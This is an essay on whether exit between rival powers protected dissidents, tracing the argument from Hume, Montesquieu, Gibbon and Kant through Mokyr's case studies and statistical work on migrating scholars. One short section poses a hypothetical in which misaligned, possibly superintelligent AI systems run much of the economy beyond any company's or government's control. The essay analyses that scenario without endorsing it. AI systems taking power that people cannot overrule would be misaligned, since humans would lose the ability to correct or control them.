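# Exit between rival powers as protection for the weak, from Europe's divided states to competing AI systems

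## The argument that rival states protect those who can leave

After the fall of Rome, no single ruler governed all of Europe. Kings, dukes, bishops and city councils each held parts of it, and a writer whom one of them wanted to silence could often move to another's territory and keep working. Since the eighteenth century, a line of philosophers and historians has argued that this division protected dissidents and inventors, although nobody designed it to do so. The division of a region or market among several independent powers is usually called fragmentation. The same reasoning may apply to other weak parties who face several strong ones, including people who depend on artificial intelligence (AI).

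The argument assumes that there are several independent powers and that some people can move between them, or can at least move their money or manuscripts. It also assumes that one of the powers gains something by taking a fugitive in, whether taxes, skill, prestige or a chance to annoy a neighbour. These conditions protect only those who leave. The argument extends the protection to those who stay by claiming that rulers hold back because they expect harsh treatment to drive people out and don't want the loss.

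That last step requires much more than the others. A king who is glad to be rid of a heretic has no reason to treat him gently just because he can leave. The heretic still survives, which matters a lot to him, but neighbours who share his opinions and have no money, Latin or friends abroad gain very little.

### From Hume to Kant

Historians usually start with the Scottish philosopher David Hume, although nobody in his account flees anywhere. In his 1742 essay *The Rise of Arts and Sciences*, Hume held that nothing favours learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states that trade and deal with one another. He was interested in how small territories check both power and authority, by which he meant the influence of reputations and received opinions.

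Hume thought power was harder to resist in a large state because people knew less about what was happening elsewhere. Each act of violence falls on some distant part, so the majority does not notice, and no discontented province dares to move first because it cannot tell what the others will do. In a small state everybody hears of such an act at once. He also thought that foreigners make good critics of intellectual authority. The French were devoted to Descartes's philosophy until other nations found its weaknesses, and Newton's theory was examined most severely outside England. China, he argued, had one language and one law, and nobody there had the courage to dispute Confucius. He made the same complaint about the medieval Church, which he considered really one large state, because its schools taught only Aristotle.

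In a footnote, Hume also noted a drawback of having rival states. He reasoned that China's emperor, with almost no neighbours to fear, let his army decay into a militia too weak to put down a general revolt, and that this weakness forced him to keep his governors under general laws. If this is right, rivals abroad give a ruler a reason to maintain an army that can also crush his subjects.

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), attributed Europe's liberty to its terrain. Natural barriers divided the continent into countries of moderate size, and a state of that size had to rule by law or else decay and fall prey to its neighbours. He also relied on a theory of climate and servile Asian temperaments that nobody need take seriously now. His chapter on commerce is more useful. Medieval princes brutally robbed Jewish merchants, and King John of England imprisoned and maimed them for their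 money. Then the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, let merchants send their wealth across borders as paper. (Montesquieu believed that Jews had invented it, a story that historians now treat as legend.) He observed that princes might gladly have lost the merchants but did not want to lose their money, so violent government became bad policy. As Céline Spector explains in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, liquid wealth could escape the sovereign's control. Unlike the heretic, then, the merchant had something the ruler wanted to keep and could lose.

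Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome, brought the flight of people into the argument. In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire* (1776), he compared the enemy of a modern tyrant with the enemy of a Roman emperor. The modern tyrant's enemy could cross a nearby border and find safety, a fortune to match his merit, freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. For the Roman emperor's enemy, the world became "a safe and dreary prison". If he crossed the frontier, he would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not know, and dependent kings who would gladly hand him back in return for the emperor's protection.

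Those dependent kings were separate rulers with lands of their own, but they were useless as a refuge because they depended on the power the fugitive was fleeing. We therefore learn little from counting the states on a map until we know which of them can safely refuse a stronger power.

Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that a state that infringes its citizens' freedom damages its commerce, which weakens it against its rivals. Rulers therefore lift the restrictions step by step, provided, he added, that they know their own interest. This mechanism, again, does not depend on anyone leaving. But Kant did not want the rivalry to last. He expected war, and the expense of constantly preparing for it, to push states into a league with a united power and common laws. He conceded that humanity's vitality might go dormant under such an arrangement.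 He did not discuss where people could go if the league itself persecuted them.

### Taxes, talent and the failure to suppress

The modern version of the argument comes from economic history. Eric Jones popularised the phrase "states system" in *The European Miracle* (1981), and the economist Douglass North wrote along similar lines in the same year. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, summarises the model that came out of their work. In this model, states resemble firms in a competitive market. They compete for tax bases and for the best citizens, and must avoid alienating either. Mokyr accepts part of the model and rejects part, and his reasons help separate three claims that people often treat as one.

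One claim is that competition between states keeps taxes down, because a prince who taxes too heavily loses his taxpayers. The record does not fit this well. Britain, the great economic success of the period, was also among the most heavily taxed countries, and Mokyr points out that most of what Europeans paid in taxes went on wars that grew out of the continent's political and religious divisions. Taxes might have been even higher under a single empire, but Britain's example makes low taxation an unlikely explanation of Europe's success.

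Some rulers did compete for gifted people and treat them well, as the argument claims. Princes sought famous scientists, partly for their advice and partly for show, and the French crown supported the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens. But Mokyr denies that competition consistently led governments to hold on to their most creative citizens. Some fled even the most tolerant countries. Rivalry between states also encouraged mercantilism, a loose set of policies for strengthening the state and raising revenue that often enriched people with political connections.

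Mokyr rests his own case on the more modest claim that many of Europe's rulers wanted to suppress ideas but failed to coordinate. Even the Protestant reformer Philip Melanchthon called on wise rulers to tame minds like that of Copernicus. But to suppress an idea, all the authorities had to agree on which orthodoxy to defend and then act together, and they rarely did. In the 1550s, the reactionary Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal who led the Catholic reaction in England. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, describes a classic "coordination failure" among the powers of reaction. His counterexample is the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, who was burned at the stake in 1415 because the conservative powers did, for once, act together.

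This claim is attractive because it assumes so little. No ruler has to be tolerant, or moderate with taxes, or a good judge of talent. Suppression fails if even one state protects the fugitive. Suppose, for illustration, that each power independently has a 0.9 probability of turning a given fugitive away. If there is only one place to try, he has a one in ten chance of shelter. Gibbon, in a later passage that Mokyr quotes, counted twelve powerful kingdoms and three respectable republics in the Europe of his day. The chance that all fifteen refuse is 0.9^15, or about 0.21, so the fugitive finds shelter roughly four times in five.

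The weak point is the assumption that the states decide independently. If all fifteen follow one church or one treaty, his chance drops back to one in ten, however many borders he crosses. Joint suppression is an agreement among rival powers to deny refuge or better terms to those who leave any one of them. The arithmetic shows why it matters more than the number of states.

Mokyr's claim also leads to restraint, but his rulers hold back because persecution has stopped working, rather than because they fear a loss, as in Kant and Montesquieu. A banned book could be printed in the next country and smuggled back, while its author, if he was lucky, lived comfortably abroad. Mokyr argues that the lack of action against heterodox thinkers after about 1600 or 1650 suggests that the authorities had accepted that they could not suppress them. By the later eighteenth century, many of them were recruiting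 their critics instead. As the risk of punishment fell, more people proposed outrageous ideas.

A ruler who despises a heretic does not fear losing him, but may still leave him alone if persecuting him is futile. But futility protects fewer people. Persecuting a philosopher is futile if his ideas come back in print, whereas a ruler can still squeeze a peasant for his grain, because the grain stays where it is. Mokyr remarks that famous scientists were far more mobile than labourers or peasants. His argument covers ideas and the people who live by them, and extending it to everyone else calls for caution.

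### Why the borders need a shared culture

In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, Mokyr himself raises the objection that Africa was also politically divided, and that India and the Middle East spent long periods split among rival rulers, but none of them had Europe's economic take-off. He concludes that fragmentation is not sufficient to produce one.

Jean Baechler, a French sociologist whom Mokyr credits as another pioneer of the idea, had already identified the missing condition, which is that political division must exist within a region that shares a culture. The market for ideas must be larger than any one ruler's territory. In a world of small, isolated islands, an invention made on one would never reach the others, and in a single empire there would be too little competition.

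Mokyr draws this as two curves. Call the degree of fragmentation *f*. As *f* rises, persecution becomes less effective, so the number of ideas that can survive it, *P*(*f*), goes up. At the same time the audience open to each thinker shrinks, so the number of ideas worth the trouble of producing, *A*(*f*), goes down. The actual output is whichever is smaller:

ideas = min{*P*(*f*), *A*(*f*)}

In a unified empire the limiting factor is *P*, and among isolated statelets it is *A*. The best achievable point is where the two curves cross. A common culture raises *A* at every level of fragmentation *f*, so the curves cross at a point with more fragmentation and more ideas. This is only a sketch of a mechanism. Neither axis has units, so it cannot be used to determine how much division is too much.

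In Europe the common culture took the form of the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who wrote to one another across borders, at first mostly in Latin. Mokyr explains its importance in terms of fixed costs. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton told his partner James Watt in 1769 that making Watt's steam engine for three counties was not worth his while, but making it for all the world was. The same is true of a treatise on astronomy, Mokyr notes in the VoxEU column, because nearly all the work comes before the first copy.

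A shared culture helps the fugitive as well as the author. Gibbon described Europe's states as generally alike in religion, language and manners, whereas his Roman could not take refuge with the tribes beyond the Danube, partly because he could not speak to them. A scholar who could teach in Latin kept most of his livelihood when he moved. Economists would say that he faced a low switching cost. A switching cost is what a person loses in money, time, data or relationships by moving from one power or supplier to another.

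### Exit and voice

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which applies them to firms, organisations and states. Exit means leaving one of these for another, or for none, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a member resigns or a subject emigrates. Voice means trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest or vote. The threat of exit is the pressure that a believable option to leave puts on a power, even when nobody leaves.

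Hirschman did not think that exit always improves matters. One of his main examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. Public money covered the losses, so the managers were barely affected when customers left, and those who left were the ones most likely to have complained. He also noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which relieved the rulers but hurt everyone who stayed. But a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave, and Gibbon's refugee became free to complain by leaving.

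### Two forms of the question about AI

Whether exit could protect people in their dealings with AI depends on who holds the power. Suppose first that companies hold it, and that people run them. A customer who dislikes how one company's system treats her, or what the company does with her data, can take her money to another. Most of the European argument applies here too. The companies are separate, each gains from the customers another loses, and their managers know it. Like Montesquieu's princes, the managers may not care much about the person, but they do care about the revenue. How easily she can switch depends on whether her files, habits and software work with the new supplier, much as a scholar's ability to move between states depended on Latin. If all the companies settle on the same terms, she gains nothing by switching.

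The other possibility is that humanity deals with several AI systems that hold power themselves. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or spending money, without a person directing each step. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it serves or affects. A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the most capable humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. If misaligned agents, perhaps superintelligent ones, came to run much of the economy and no company or government could overrule them, people might still move their work, business or allegiance from a system that treated them badly to a rival that treated them better.

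It is much less clear that competing AI systems would gain by taking people in. Europe's princes, including the vicious ones, needed subjects to pay taxes, fight and trade. An AI system that could produce most of what it needed without human help would gain little when people arrived and lose little when they left, so the fear of loss that moved Montesquieu's princes might never arise. Mokyr's version of the argument requires less, because it would be enough for one system to shelter people for its own reasons, even just to weaken a rival, so long as the others could not agree to stop it.

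## Thinkers who fled, and those who were caught

Mokyr illustrates his argument with the lives of ten troublesome thinkers. He calls them "successful rebels" because their ideas survived, though one of them died in a massacre and another spent 27 years in prison. He credits the survival of their ideas to their skill at setting Europe's powers against one another. To stay alive, the thinkers had to escape in time, find someone who would pay them, and take refuge with a ruler who disagreed with the one they were fleeing.

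### A protector with a quarrel of his own

Lorenzo Valla, a Roman humanist born about 1406, taught rhetoric in Pavia until 1433, when he had to flee after attacking the language of a jurist whom the lawyers there revered. Two years later he found work with Alfonso of Aragon, who was trying to capture Naples and fighting Pope Eugenius IV over it. In 1440 Valla wrote a treatise showing that the Donation of Constantine, a document the popes used to justify their worldly power, was a forgery. It would have been reckless to write this in Rome, but it was useful to Alfonso in his fight with the pope.

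Valla denied writing the *Oratio* out of hatred for the pope. Camporeale, in *Lorenzo Valla's Oratio on the Pseudo-Donation of Constantine*, quotes a letter of 1443 in which Valla claimed to have acted for truth, for religion and for a certain renown. The encyclopedia article *Valla, Lorenzo* treats the work as a professional plea on behalf of his protector, Alfonso, and gives this as the reason Rome later forgave it. Both accounts may be right. Valla's safety, though, depended more on Alfonso's motives than on his own, and Alfonso's circumstances soon changed.

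In 1443 King Alfonso made peace with the pope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lorenzo Valla*, Valla's enemies at court took advantage of this and staged an inquisitorial trial after he denied that the apostles had written the Apostles' Creed. Alfonso rescued him, but Valla now depended on the king's favour alone, because the quarrel that had made him valuable was over. In 1447, under a new pope, he went to work for the papacy, whose claims he had refuted, and he later became papal secretary.

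### Moving on, again and again

Johann Joachim Becher (1635–1682) was a German alchemist and engineer who helped found the phlogiston theory of combustion. In Mokyr's account, he worked in turn for the Elector of Bavaria, the Emperor and several smaller princes, leaving each time his rivals prevailed. In Vienna he played the Emperor off against the imperial treasury. When he had no German patrons left, he went to England.

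Becher's enemies seem to have been competitors for office rather than persecutors, so his career mainly shows that a divided Germany offered a clever man many employers. It does not show that any of them treated him better for fear of losing him, since they kept letting him go.

Jan Amos Comenius had a much harder time. He was a Protestant educational reformer from Moravia, in today's Czech Republic, and according to Mokyr he fled to Poland early in the Thirty Years War. He then accepted an invitation to Britain, left because of the civil war there, returned to Poland by way of Sweden and Hungary, and finally fled another war to Amsterdam, where he died in 1670. He wrote the leading Latin textbook of his generation, and Mokyr reports that Harvard College invited him, among others, to be its president. His reputation must have made it easier to find the next host.

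Comenius always had somewhere to go, but war drove most of his moves, and Europe's political and religious divisions had caused much of the fighting. If fragmentation gave him places of refuge, it also created some of the dangers he was fleeing.

### Two professors and their kings

Pierre Bayle, born in 1647 to a poor family of French Protestants, converted to Catholicism as a student and then changed his mind. French law punished such relapses severely, so he fled to Geneva. He returned to France in 1674 in disguise, under the name "Bâle", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle (1647–1706)*, and soon obtained a post at the Protestant academy in Sedan. Louis XIV closed the academy in 1681. Bayle and his colleague Pierre Jurieu then left for Rotterdam, where Bayle was safe and drew a salary from a school that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's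 *Pierre Bayle* (2003), the city founded for the two men.

From there he attacked French intolerance in print. The king had the Paris hangman burn one of his books, which Mokyr thinks brought it enormous publicity. The authorities could not arrest the author, so in 1685 they imprisoned his elder brother Jacob instead, and Jacob died in his cell from the conditions there.

This case is awkward for the larger argument that the possibility of exit also protects those who stay. The French state could not reach the man who had left, so it punished his brother instead.

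Rotterdam's tolerance had limits. Jurieu turned against Bayle and accused him of atheism, and in 1693 Bayle lost his chair. He also had to answer for scandalous passages in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, and agreed to cut the worst of them. According to Mokyr, so many would-be buyers protested that the publisher printed the original text as an appendix. Bayle's penalties were mild by the standards of the time.

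King Frederick William I of Prussia expelled Christian Wolff, the most influential German philosopher between Leibniz and Kant. In a 1721 lecture at Halle, Wolff had argued that people could learn virtue from Confucian moral philosophy, which implied that morality did not need Christian revelation. His colleagues in theology were Pietists, members of a Lutheran devotional movement, and had connections to the king. According to a story repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian Wolff* (2006), they persuaded the king that Wolff's philosophy threatened military discipline, because nobody could punish a deserter if God had arranged everything in advance.

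In November 1723 the king gave Wolff 48 hours to leave his lands or be hanged. Wolff left as soon as the order reached Halle, stopping just across the river Saale, in Saxony, to refund his students for the lectures he would not give. Leipzig and Marburg offered him posts at once. He chose Marburg, whose Calvinist university needed a special exemption to employ a Lutheran.

The king came to regret expelling Wolff. He tried and failed to lure him back in 1733, and in 1736 he lifted a ban on teaching Wolff's books. Wolff returned only in December 1740, after the king's son Frederick the Great, who admired him, took the throne. According to *Big Names*, an article in the Halle university magazine Campus Halensis, the expulsion ended, at least for a time, an era that had made the university hugely popular.

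Kant expected rulers to learn that persecution harms them, and Frederick William apparently did, but only after he had lost Wolff and about ten years had passed. Wolff could obviously find work elsewhere, but this did not restrain the king in 1723, when he chose exile as the punishment. Few of the king's subjects could have taught him the same lesson by leaving, because most would not have been missed.

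### Staying near the border, and sending the books across

Voltaire avoided having to flee by living near a border. In the 1750s he bought an estate at Ferney, in France but close to Switzerland. According to Mokyr, he could slip out of France if the authorities came for him, while living on the French side let him keep a private theatre, which Geneva's rules forbade. Of all Mokyr's examples, this comes closest to a pure threat of exit, because each government had only a weak hold on him. The arrangement also required enough money to buy an estate in the right place.

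Sending a manuscript abroad cost far less than moving its author, who would need a salary on arrival. The Italian friar Tommaso Campanella was a prisoner in Naples when Tobias Adami, a man of letters from Saxony, visited him in 1612. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tommaso Campanella* records that Adami published some of Campanella's most important writings in Frankfurt between 1617 and 1623. Campanella was locked up in a Neapolitan fortress throughout those years.

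This route depended on a press the persecutor did not control. Mokyr points out that strong authorities could ban or control printing, and that nobody in the Ottoman Empire printed a book in Arabic script before 1729.

### What the victims lacked

Campanella had many powerful friends, but he could not leave. Mokyr credits the Emperor Rudolf and Duke Maximilian of Bavaria, among others, with pressing for better treatment, and Campanella wrote seven books in his cell. Mokyr attributes his life sentence to anti-Spanish activity rather than heresy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court in Spanish-ruled Naples tried him for both. He escaped execution by pretending to be mad. The rebellion charge probably explains why foreign princes could soften his imprisonment but not end it, since governments do not readily release people they suspect of plotting to overthrow them.

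In 1626, Pope Urban VIII secured Tommaso Campanella's release from prison after almost 27 years by applying directly to the king of Spain. A new conspiracy in Calabria put Campanella in danger again in 1634, and a cardinal and the French ambassador helped him escape disguised as a friar, according to Catholic Answers' *Tommaso Campanella*. France was glad to embarrass Spain, and Louis XIII received him with favour. Exit worked for Campanella once he was physically able to leave.

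Petrus Ramus could travel freely but still ended up back in Paris. A philosopher known for attacking Aristotle, he became a Protestant in the 1560s, which lost him the support of his patron, the Cardinal of Lorraine. He spent 1568 to 1570 looking for a post in Germany and Switzerland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petrus Ramus* reports that the ruler of the Palatinate promised him a chair at Heidelberg, but the professors blocked the appointment. He also failed to find a post in Strasbourg, and Theodore Beza, Calvin's successor in Geneva, warned him to stay away from that city because of his hostility to Aristotle.

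These cities disagreed with Catholic Paris about religion, but many of their scholars shared its respect for Aristotle. Ramus could have lived in one of these cities, though apparently not as a professor. He went home in 1570, and Mokyr notes that the king had promised to protect him personally. Two years later, he was murdered during the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants. Many reference works blame an academic rival, but the encyclopedia article *Ramus, Peter (1515–1572)* finds no demonstrable basis for the charge.

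Giordano Bruno had neither money nor family connections, and he was rude to nearly everyone. After fleeing his convent in Naples in 1576, he wandered through Italy, France, Switzerland, England, Germany and Bohemia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giordano Bruno* calls him the only known philosopher of his century whom all three major confessions excommunicated. The Catholics did so in 1576, the Calvinists in 1579 and the Lutherans in 1589.

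In 1591 Bruno returned to Italy, and the following spring his host in Venice denounced him to the Venetian Inquisition. Rome asked for him in September. As an independent republic, Venice could have refused, and it hesitated for several months before handing him over in January 1593. The authorities in Rome burned him alive in 1600. Alfonso had sheltered Valla during a quarrel with Rome that made Valla worth protecting, but Venice had no such reason to protect Bruno.

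Protestant Geneva burned Miguel Servetus for his religious doctrines in 1553, though it gave refuge to others, including Bayle, who later fled there from France. Geneva and Rome were bitter opponents, but both were willing to kill people for heresy.

Catholics and Protestants alike detested Bernardino Ochino, a preacher from Siena, but he survived because they never shut him out everywhere at once. He fled the Roman Inquisition to Geneva and later moved to England, which he had to leave when the Catholic Mary Tudor came to the throne. Zurich then expelled him, and so did Poland, at the papacy's urging. He died in Moravia, old and still free.

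The authorities in Toulouse burned Lucilio Vanini for atheism in 1619. A persecuted Protestant could look for a Protestant prince, but no European state professed atheism, so no ruler had a religious reason to take Vanini's side. Even in Rotterdam, Bayle lost his chair decades later partly because he was accused of atheism. He had used Vanini in print as his favourite modern example of a virtuous atheist.

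Mokyr regards Servetus, Bruno and Vanini as exceptions, victims of a retreating power who "had been careless". Bruno did take a grave risk by returning to Italy. But the explanation is too convenient, because almost anyone who gets caught can be called careless. It also implies that caution required no sacrifice, when a writer's most reliable precaution was to publish nothing.

### Two scholars from China

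Mokyr describes two Chinese lives for contrast. One was that of Chu Shun-shui, an independent-minded scholar who stayed loyal to the Ming dynasty after its overthrow in 1644 and fled abroad. Annam, in today's Vietnam, imprisoned him, and Japan refused him permission to stay twice before granting it. He became an adviser to a Japanese lord and gained a considerable following. His work remained unknown in China until Chinese refugees found it in Japan after 1898.

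So Chu did find a refuge, but it was harder to enter than Rotterdam, and his books did not get back to readers at home as Bayle's did. A language barrier cannot explain this, because educated people in Japan and Vietnam read classical Chinese. Chu is also an imperfect match for Bruno or Bayle because he fled a change of dynasty rather than persecution for his ideas.

Chen Menglei edited one of the largest books ever produced, an encyclopedia of 10,000 chapters published in 1726 with imperial sponsorship. The authorities arrested and deported him twice, and the emperor had Chen's name removed from the work. Mokyr considers this the more typical career, and says that banishment in China meant expulsion from "the land of civilization". Wolff, by comparison, had two job offers almost as soon as he crossed the river.

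Mokyr does not say how Chen angered the emperor, though, so we cannot tell whether Chen's ideas were the cause. Two lives picked to make a point are also weak evidence about a whole empire. Mokyr says a proper comparison would need much fuller records of Asian scholars than he had.

### What these lives cannot tell us

Mokyr chose his ten Europeans because their innovations had survived and caught on. People whom the authorities silenced early could not qualify, and most of them left nothing for a historian to find. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a country hold dangerous opinions. Of these, 20 escape and publish abroad, 10 are burned at the stake, and 70 keep quiet or vanish into a local jail. The surviving books and trial records would name only 30 people, so exit would seem to have helped two thirds of them when it helped only a fifth of the original 100.

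We only occasionally learn of thinkers who kept silent. Copernicus delayed publishing his great book, and the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista della Porta stopped his experiments in hatching chickens in incubators after the Inquisition accused him of sorcery in 1588. We know about these two because they were already famous or soon would be.

The biographies may also miss some of the good that exit did. Mokyr observes that some important innovators never had to flee because their rulers had already realised that persecution was pointless, and a collection of escapes leaves these people out. This bias makes the argument for exit look weaker while the other makes it look stronger, and collecting more life stories would not show which is larger.

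Fugitives who survived could still lose their families and belongings. Comenius lost his family and his books along the way, and Ramus lost his library in the Catholic reaction in Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bayle's father and both his brothers died within two years. We know how his brother Jacob died because Bayle was famous. Most of the people who stayed behind had no famous relative, and nobody recorded what happened to them.

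## Statistical studies of fragmentation, migration and creativity

Economists have used biographical databases to study how often people escaped and how their escapes affected others, which ten remarkable lives cannot show. These databases record where thousands of scientists, professors and writers were born, worked and died, and economists have compared them with maps of Europe's shifting borders. Some of the results concern the protection of persons, while others concern creativity or economic growth. The distinction matters because a ruler can promote creativity or growth while treating people badly.

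### A sample of 1,185 thinkers

Mokyr made an early attempt at such a study in 2005, in the same draft paper where he tells the stories of his ten rebels. He collected 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, nearly all of them European. For each, he counted moves, checked whether the person died in the state where he was born, and measured the distance between the towns of birth and death.

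On average they moved 3.72 times. Germans moved 5.09 times and the French 2.83, roughly what one would expect if a patchwork of small states offered more employers or more reasons to flee. But he counted every change of town, including moves between two towns under the same king, so these averages reflect general mobility more than exit from a state. Deaths outside the home state are a closer measure of exit. He counted these in two ways, once treating every German or Italian state as a separate country, and once treating Germany, Italy and Britain as single countries.

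| Born | Average moves | Died outside home state | Same, with Germany, Italy and Britain as single countries | Average miles from birthplace to place of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.23 | 44.7% | 21.1% | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 4.82 | 50.0% | 26.2% | 265 |
| 1550–1600 | 3.87 | 46.0% | 21.7% | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 3.37 | 23.7% | 13.7% | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 3.31 | 31.6% | 12.3% | 305 |
| 1700–1750 | 3.62 | 33.5% | 16.5% | 384 |

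Half of those born between 1500 and 1550 died outside their home state, compared with about 34% of those born between 1700 and 1750. The share halved for people born after 1600 and then partly recovered.

Mokyr had predicted that migration would decline, because fewer people would need to flee once rulers had learned that persecution was futile. He writes that all three of his measures point the same way, but people born after 1700 died farther from their birthplaces, on average, than any earlier group. He also could not distinguish people who fled from those who moved for ordinary reasons, such as a university place or a better salary, without studying each life individually.

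### Why a threat that works is hard to count

Better data would not remove the main difficulty. Suppose that *N* people in a country hold dangerous opinions, that the ruler persecutes a fraction *p* of them, and that a fraction *x* of the persecuted can get away. Then

refugees = *N* × *p* × *x*

The number of refugees can be a poor measure of how much the freedom to leave protects people. In a hypothetical country with 100 dissidents and closed borders, the ruler might persecute 40 of them, and nobody would leave. If half of those he persecuted could escape, he might hold back and persecute 20, of whom ten would leave. If anyone could escape, he might persecute only two, and both would leave. Exit protects the most people in this last case, but a historian would count only two refugees, nearly as few as when the borders were closed.

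So the fall in migration in Mokyr's percentages could mean that rulers had stopped persecuting people because those people could leave. It could equally mean that rulers had become tolerant for some unrelated reason, or that leaving had become harder.

Rivalry between states can restrain rulers even without exit. Potrafke and Vaubel (2016), in *The Interjurisdictional Migration of European Authors of Liberty, 1660*, mention two other routes. Citizens can compare their government with a neighbouring one and complain, which economists call yardstick competition. A ruler with dangerous neighbours may also grant liberties to raise the morale of his troops.

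To isolate the effect of the threat of exit, researchers would need to know how rulers treated the people who stayed, and to find an event that made leaving easier or harder without changing the rulers' own attitudes. Few records allow this over several centuries, so most researchers have measured something related instead, usually migrants, publications or famous people.

### Authors of liberty

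Potrafke and Vaubel argue that one part of the theory can still be tested, which is whether repression made people emigrate. If it did not, rulers would have had no exodus to fear and the theory would fail. To test this, they asked 40 experts to name European authors who had advocated a liberal order, and kept those with an entry in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Wikipedia or a similar source. This left 401 authors from 20 countries between 1660 and 1961. Of these, 197 emigrated at least once because of political repression, 41 emigrated only for other reasons, and 163 never emigrated.

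The two economists then estimated how much an author's chance of emigrating in any given year of adult life rose after four kinds of event. It rose by about 13.3 percentage points when a totalitarian regime took over, 12.5 when an authoritarian monarchy returned, 7.7 after a foreign occupation and 6.4 after the suppression of liberal protests. These effects are big, because the data imply that even the authors who emigrated at some time moved only about once for every 40 years of adult life. Allowing for differences between decades shrinks the estimates, to 10.4 points for a totalitarian takeover and 2.5 for suppressed protests, but does not remove them. Some authors took up to five years to leave.

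This is good evidence that persecuted writers used the exits they had, so it bears on the protection of persons. It is much weaker evidence that the possibility of exit restrained rulers. The data include only cases in which a government repressed people who could leave, and often did, so rulers who decided against repression are missing.

A country's size made very little difference to whether authors left, though it should matter if fragmentation is what protects people. Halving a country's area raised an author's yearly chance of leaving by about an eighth of a percentage point. Authors were also more likely to leave poor countries, and to leave when other countries were rich. Occupation mattered more, with about 86% of the journalists and publishers emigrating at some point, compared with 43% of the economists.

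The sample is also obviously slanted. Most of the experts belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of classical liberals, or were recommended by its members, and emigration may have made some authors famous. Potrafke and Vaubel reply, fairly, that staying and becoming a martyr can also make an author famous, but they advise against applying their results to people who are not well known. They also suspect that rulers lost more when merchants and inventors left than when "somewhat unruly social thinkers" did, but data on merchants and inventors are harder to find.

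### The Huguenots and what Prussia gained

The Huguenots, or French Protestants, who fled France did consist largely of people with trades, but Potrafke and Vaubel left their flight out because its causes were purely religious. The Edict of Nantes had given the Huguenots the right to worship and run their own schools in 1598. Louis XIV wore these rights down for years, partly by lodging soldiers in Protestant homes until the family converted, and he revoked the edict in October 1685. He ordered the pastors to convert or leave within two weeks. Other Huguenots had to stay, and men caught at the frontier could end up rowing in the galleys.

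The king evidently understood that the Huguenots were worth keeping. This gave him a reason to treat them gently, as Montesquieu and Kant expected, but he closed the border instead. By the usual estimates, 150,000 to 200,000 people still got out, mainly to the Dutch Republic, England, Switzerland and the German states. Perhaps three quarters of a million Huguenots had lived in France, so the great majority stayed and converted, at least outwardly.

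Frederick William, the Elector of Brandenburg and ruler of Prussia, replied within weeks with the Edict of Potsdam. He invited the refugees to his lands and offered them empty houses, building materials, several years free of tax, help in starting workshops and church services in French. He was a Calvinist like them, and the Thirty Years War had emptied many of his towns. About 20,000 came. (His grandson was the king who gave Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave, so a family's record as hosts can be short.)

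The economist Erik Hornung measured how this hospitality affected Prussian textile manufacturing in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014). He matched lists of Huguenot settlers from 1700 with records of what textile manufactories used and produced in 1802. Simply comparing towns could mislead, because the refugees may have picked towns that were going to prosper anyway. Hornung therefore used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years War to predict how many refugees it received, since the Elector was settling them in depopulated towns. He found that towns with more Huguenots had substantially more productive textile manufactories a century later. The method assumes that wartime losses had no other lasting effect on a town's textile productivity, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

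Hornung's result is about growth, but it supports part of the argument about protection by showing that a ruler can gain a lot by taking in fugitives. It does not show that the Elector acted for this gain, and he could hardly have foreseen the accounts of 1802. Nor does it measure what France lost, and a persecutor's restraint depends on his own losses rather than on his neighbour's gains. Louis XIV persecuted this minority even though it was large, skilled and visibly mobile.

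### Professors on the move

How much a refuge helped a scholar depended on the job he could get there. In *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*, de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues studied how professors chose among universities between 1000 and 1800. Their database covers about 48,000 scholars, each of whom could choose from about 100 universities on average. They measured a scholar's ability by his presence in today's library catalogues and on Wikipedia, and a university's standing by its five best recent scholars. They then used a statistical model to estimate how a university's distance and standing affected the chance that a given scholar would work there.

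Scholars preferred good universities and ones close to their birthplace. Distance deterred abler scholars less, and a university's reputation attracted them more. Latin made it easier for scholars to move, as did a licence the Church granted from the end of the thirteenth century, which allowed anyone with a doctorate to teach at any university in Europe. Fragmentation gave professors a choice of employers, but they relied on a single Church to make their qualifications valid across Europe.

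The team also estimated how much this market added to the output of Europe's universities. They compared the model's predictions with those for an imaginary Europe in which scholars cared about distance and the fixed attractions of each place but ignored academic standing. The market raised output by about 54% before the Black Death, 33% before the invention of printing, and 30% after the rise of Protestantism. After 1650 the gain fell to 10–15%.

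These percentages depend heavily on an assumption about how much scholars gain from one another's company. In the main version, a university's output is the square of the sum of the square roots of its members' abilities. Two scholars with an ability of 9 each would produce 9 + 9 = 18 if they worked apart, but (3 + 3)² = 36 at the same university. If the model instead assumed that company makes no difference, the gain from the market would be zero. With a stronger assumption, the gain reaches 90% in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. De la Croix and colleagues say they have no causal evidence that the market set off the Scientific Revolution. A city that mistreated its professors presumably risked losing them, but the study is about creativity and does not examine how cities treated anyone.

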